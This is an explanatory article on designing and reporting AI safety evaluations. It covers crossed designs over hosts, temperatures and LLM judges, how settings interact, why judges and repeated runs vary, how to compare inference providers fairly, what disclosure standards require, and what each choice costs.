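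*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, applies generalizability theory, which studies how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others. Under this theory, agreement between runs that share a prompt and a model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the effects of temperature, model and scoring method average out only when researchers vary these choices. Researchers who don't average over these choices should report how much the choices change the result.

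### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the evaluator tests every combination of settings on the same prompts. With 200 prompts, two hosts, two temperatures and five repetitions, this takes 4,000 outputs. Having two judges label every output gives 8,000 verdicts without generating more outputs.

Suppose host B cuts long replies short, including half of the harmful ones. Judge 1 labels an unfinished reply based on the text present, while judge 2 counts it as safe. The hosts and judges are otherwise identical. Each rate in the table comes from 1,000 verdicts and excludes random error.

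| Host | Temperature | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| A | 1 | 14% | 14% |
| B | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| B | 1 | 14% | 7% |

The main effect of a setting with two options is the difference between the average results for each option, taken across all the other settings. The average failure rate is 12% on host A and 9% on host B, so the host's main effect is three points. Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the other. With judge 1 the host makes no difference, but with judge 2 switching from host A to host B lowers the average failure rate from 12% to 6%. The main effect of three points is the average of these zero-point and six-point differences, so it's wrong for both judges.

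Changing one setting at a time would miss this problem. An evaluator who starts with host A and judge 1 at temperature 0 gets a rate of 10%. Switching only the host or only the judge still gives 10%. The rate falls to 5% only when both change.

Temperature multiplies the rate by 1.4 in all four combinations of the other settings, but it adds four points in three of them and two points in the fourth. It therefore also seems to interact with the other settings when the evaluator compares differences, but not when the evaluator compares ratios. Publishing the rate for every combination lets readers make either comparison.

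The table shows where the judges disagree. To find out why, the evaluator can read the transcripts that got different labels. In this example, they all come from host B and stop mid-sentence. Raising the length limit would solve the problem. If the host doesn't allow that, the evaluator can report unfinished answers as a separate category.

When Fogliato and colleagues replaced the model that played the user in their deception test, GPT-5.5's failure rate fell from 18% to below 10%. They note that a lower rate with a different simulated user could mean that the tested model behaved better or had fewer chances to fail.

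A crossed design uses every output in several comparisons. The temperature and host comparisons each have 2,000 outputs on each side. The judge comparison is more precise because both judges label the same outputs. On host B they disagree on 120 of 2,000 outputs, so the six-point gap between them has a standard error of only about half a point. For claims about similar prompts outside the test, however, the sample is still 200 prompts, because the 40 verdicts on each prompt are related.

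### Why two hosts say little about all hosts

Two hosts are enough to show that the host can matter, but not to estimate how much hosts vary in general. Suppose two randomly chosen hosts give failure rates three points apart, which is a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If rates across all hosts follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.9 to 68 points. With six hosts and the same measured standard deviation, it would run from 1.3 to 5.2 points.

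Agreement between two hosts is also weak evidence that the rest are sound. If one host in five has a serious fault, two randomly chosen hosts will both be free of it 64% of the time. Evaluators also tend to pick well-known hosts rather than choosing at random, and there are many to choose from. Pape and colleagues counted 51 managed platforms and 28 routers, in addition to the engines that people can run themselves.

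An evaluator with two hosts should therefore report a result for each, rather than average them and present the error bar as covering all hosts. Fogliato and colleagues similarly say that more transcripts make their own test's result more precise, but that a claim about ordinary use would need a separate argument connecting the test to that use.

### Which check to run first

The easiest checks use the saved transcripts. The evaluator can count empty and unfinished replies, then have another judge relabel all the transcripts. ASSERT, the software that Fogliato and colleagues built for their test, saves the results of each stage so researchers can repeat the judging without generating new conversations.

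Adding a second judge is usually more informative than collecting more verdicts from the first. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge. If one verdict has a variance of 14 units, 13 from the choice of judge and one from chance, averaging ten verdicts from the same judge would lower the variance to 13.1, while averaging one verdict from each of two judges would lower it to 7. Both judges need the same definition of harm, because a judge with an extra criterion is measuring something else.

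The next step is to rerun the prompts that look unstable because their labels vary between repetitions or the judges disagree. Running 20 such prompts 20 more times each requires 400 outputs, compared with 4,000 for the whole set. These outputs can show whether a prompt fails half the time or failed once by chance, but they aren't suitable for estimating the overall failure rate.

A single run gives each prompt only one label, so the evaluator must first repeat a random sample of prompts to find any with mixed labels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) repeated 10% of its benchmark with five seeds and found little variation in the scores. It also had a second judge rescore two pairs of models. The gap between the models stayed almost the same in one pair, but the ranking reversed in the other.

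Changing the host usually takes the most work, since it requires new outputs and often a new account or installation, but a small sample is enough to reveal a severe fault like the one in the DeepSeek R1 case. An evaluator who sees garbled text or many empty replies should try another host first despite the extra work, because another judge or more outputs from the same host would only confirm the problem.

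### Making a fair comparison between hosts

Interleaving the conditions keeps a change over time from being mistaken for a difference between hosts. The evaluator can divide the 4,000 outputs into five rounds, run at different times of day. In each round, the evaluator sends each prompt to all four combinations of host and temperature, in random order, before moving to the next prompt. If host B changes after the third round, its results in the last two rounds will differ from those in the first three, while host A's will stay about the same.

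When two hosts give different results, the evaluator needs a reference to tell which one is faulty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run a small set of questions first, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. Epoch AI suggests the developer's own interface as a possible reference, but notes that its data security is often weaker than other providers', which matters for a private test.

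This comparison also needs repeated runs. Epoch AI says evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times, but it ran its own provider test only four times to save money. With 198 questions and a score of 75%, random sampling gives the average of four runs a standard error of up to 1.5 points, compared with up to 0.5 points for 32 runs.

How an evaluation handles failed requests can also create a difference between hosts. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed, because it wanted the results to reflect unreliable service. For its public benchmark results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. In a safety test, errors should be counted separately so that an unreliable host doesn't look safer.

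Because a science test can miss changes in refusals, the evaluator should also send some of the safety prompts to the reference.

### What to report

Pape and colleagues recommend different disclosures depending on how much control the evaluator has over the host.

| Host | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Engine and version; exact model files and number format; hardware; sampling settings; how the software applied the chat template; optimization settings such as prefix caching |
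| Managed provider | Provider; exact model name; date; all settings sent with the request; any model revision or system fingerprint that the provider returns |
| Router | Router and version; rules for choosing a provider; provider and model that answered each request, if available; whether the router could retry or switch providers; request settings and relevant details from each response |

For a self-hosted model, they also recommend publishing the software environment, for example as a container (a package of all the software needed for the run). Providers can change hidden parts of their service, so evaluators should repeat important tests and treat the results as specific to the date they were run.

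Pape and colleagues want evaluators who use several engines to report the variation between repeated runs separately from the differences between engines. For public leaderboards, they suggest testing each model on both a reference engine and a fast one, where feasible, and publishing the gap.

The evaluation should report the judge in the same detail, including its exact model version, full instructions, sampling settings and measured error rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges were 96.5% accurate on average at classifying answers, but changing the judge model still moved their leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. Reporting only that "we used a language model as a judge" therefore omits choices that can substantially change the failure rate.

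Per-prompt results let other researchers make paired comparisons and find interactions. A useful file has one row per verdict, with the prompt's identifier, repetition number, host, temperature, time, reason the reply ended, judge and label. If the outputs are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can still release this file without their text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, and the exact version of the evaluation code.

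Evaluators should also state whether their confidence intervals cover similar prompts or, like NIST's benchmark accuracy, only the prompts tested.

### What evaluators disclose in 2026

Official guidance is still new. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network completed its first best-practice document in July.

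The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers, who tested 14 models with five runs per task, say they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also recommend varying prompt wording, data format and faults such as timeouts.

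The international network recommends using an established evaluation framework, such as the UK institute's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, instead of writing one from scratch. These programs send the prompts, handle errors and log the results in a standard way, which makes an evaluation easier to repeat. The evaluator still has to choose the hosts, judges and number of repetitions.

Published evaluations vary in which sources of variation they measure, as these four examples show.

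| Evaluation | Repetitions | Uncertainty reported | Configurations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape and colleagues | 12 seeds | Standard deviation between seeds | Six engines |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Three new sets of conversations and five new sets of verdicts for the baseline | 90% intervals, which leave out judge error | Three judges, two simulated users and three standards of evidence |
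| *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* | Five seeds on 10% of the benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Two judges for four models |
| Artificial Analysis' provider index | 3 to 25, depending on the test | 95% intervals | Each provider and a reference |

These four evaluations are more thorough than most, because three of them set out to study measurement or providers. None of them crosses hosts with judges in the comparisons listed, so those comparisons couldn't detect an interaction like the one in the example with host B.

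Anthropic reports margins of error for both configurations of its harmful-request test on Claude Fable 5.1. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, they correspond to about 3,600 independent outputs on the programming interface and 28,000 on claude.ai. But readers can't tell from the margin alone whether 3,600 outputs came from 3,600 prompts or from 360 prompts repeated ten times, and they need to know this to generalise the result to other prompts.

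Research papers often don't even name the engine they used. Pape and colleagues found 460 papers whose linked code was missing, and only 180 of those named the engine in the text.

### Is full crossing too expensive?

The cost depends mostly on the length of the task. If each answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, 4,000 answers cost $10. In Artificial Analysis' test suite, gpt-oss-120b costs $0.35 per task on several providers, so 4,000 tasks would cost $1,400. Long agent tasks on a leading model can cost far more. Each extra setting with two values also doubles the number of combinations.

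Crossing doesn't have to increase the number of outputs. An evaluator who can generate 4,000 outputs could produce 20 per prompt under one configuration, or five per prompt under each of four. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error for the tested prompts would be at most 0.5 percentage points in the single configuration and 0.9 points in each of the four. Testing four configurations makes the estimate for each one less precise, but it lets the evaluator check whether they differ.

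A smaller crossed test can find large faults. Fifty prompts, two hosts, two temperatures and one repetition require 200 outputs. If random variation changes the label on 10% of the prompts between hosts, the difference between the hosts has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The test would then detect a nine-point gap about four times out of five. It would probably detect a host as faulty as Targon but could easily miss the six-point gap in the example.

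Another way to save money is to test only some of the combinations. With two hosts, two temperatures and two length limits, there are eight combinations, but four are enough to estimate the three main effects:

- host A, temperature 0, short limit
- host A, temperature 1, long limit
- host B, temperature 0, long limit
- host B, temperature 1, short limit

Each host appears once with each temperature and once with each length limit. The estimates are reliable only if the settings don't interact, because this design can't separate the effect of the host from an interaction between temperature and length limit. A host that cuts replies short could easily cause such interactions, so it's safer to drop combinations of settings that have no obvious connection and to have every judge label every output.

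The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. For a safety test with saved transcripts, adding a second judge is a sensible first step because it requires no new outputs from the model being tested.

### When one configuration is enough

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers, with a fixed engine version and temperature, doesn't need to know how the model behaves on other hosts. Its evaluators should test the model in that configuration and use the budget for more prompts and repetitions.

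Even when the host and temperature are fixed, the judge still needs checking because it is part of the evaluation, not the product. A lenient judge could make the hospital's system look safe without changing what patients or staff receive. A second judge or a set of human labels can help detect this.

The test also has to use the configuration that people will use, including the system prompt, length limit and safety filters. If the hospital buys access from a provider instead, the provider may later change the service, so the evaluators would need to repeat part of the test regularly, with the same prompts and judge, to check whether the result still holds. If the hospital uses a router, the evaluators should test through it under normal conditions and record which provider answers each request, so that they notice when the mix of providers changes.
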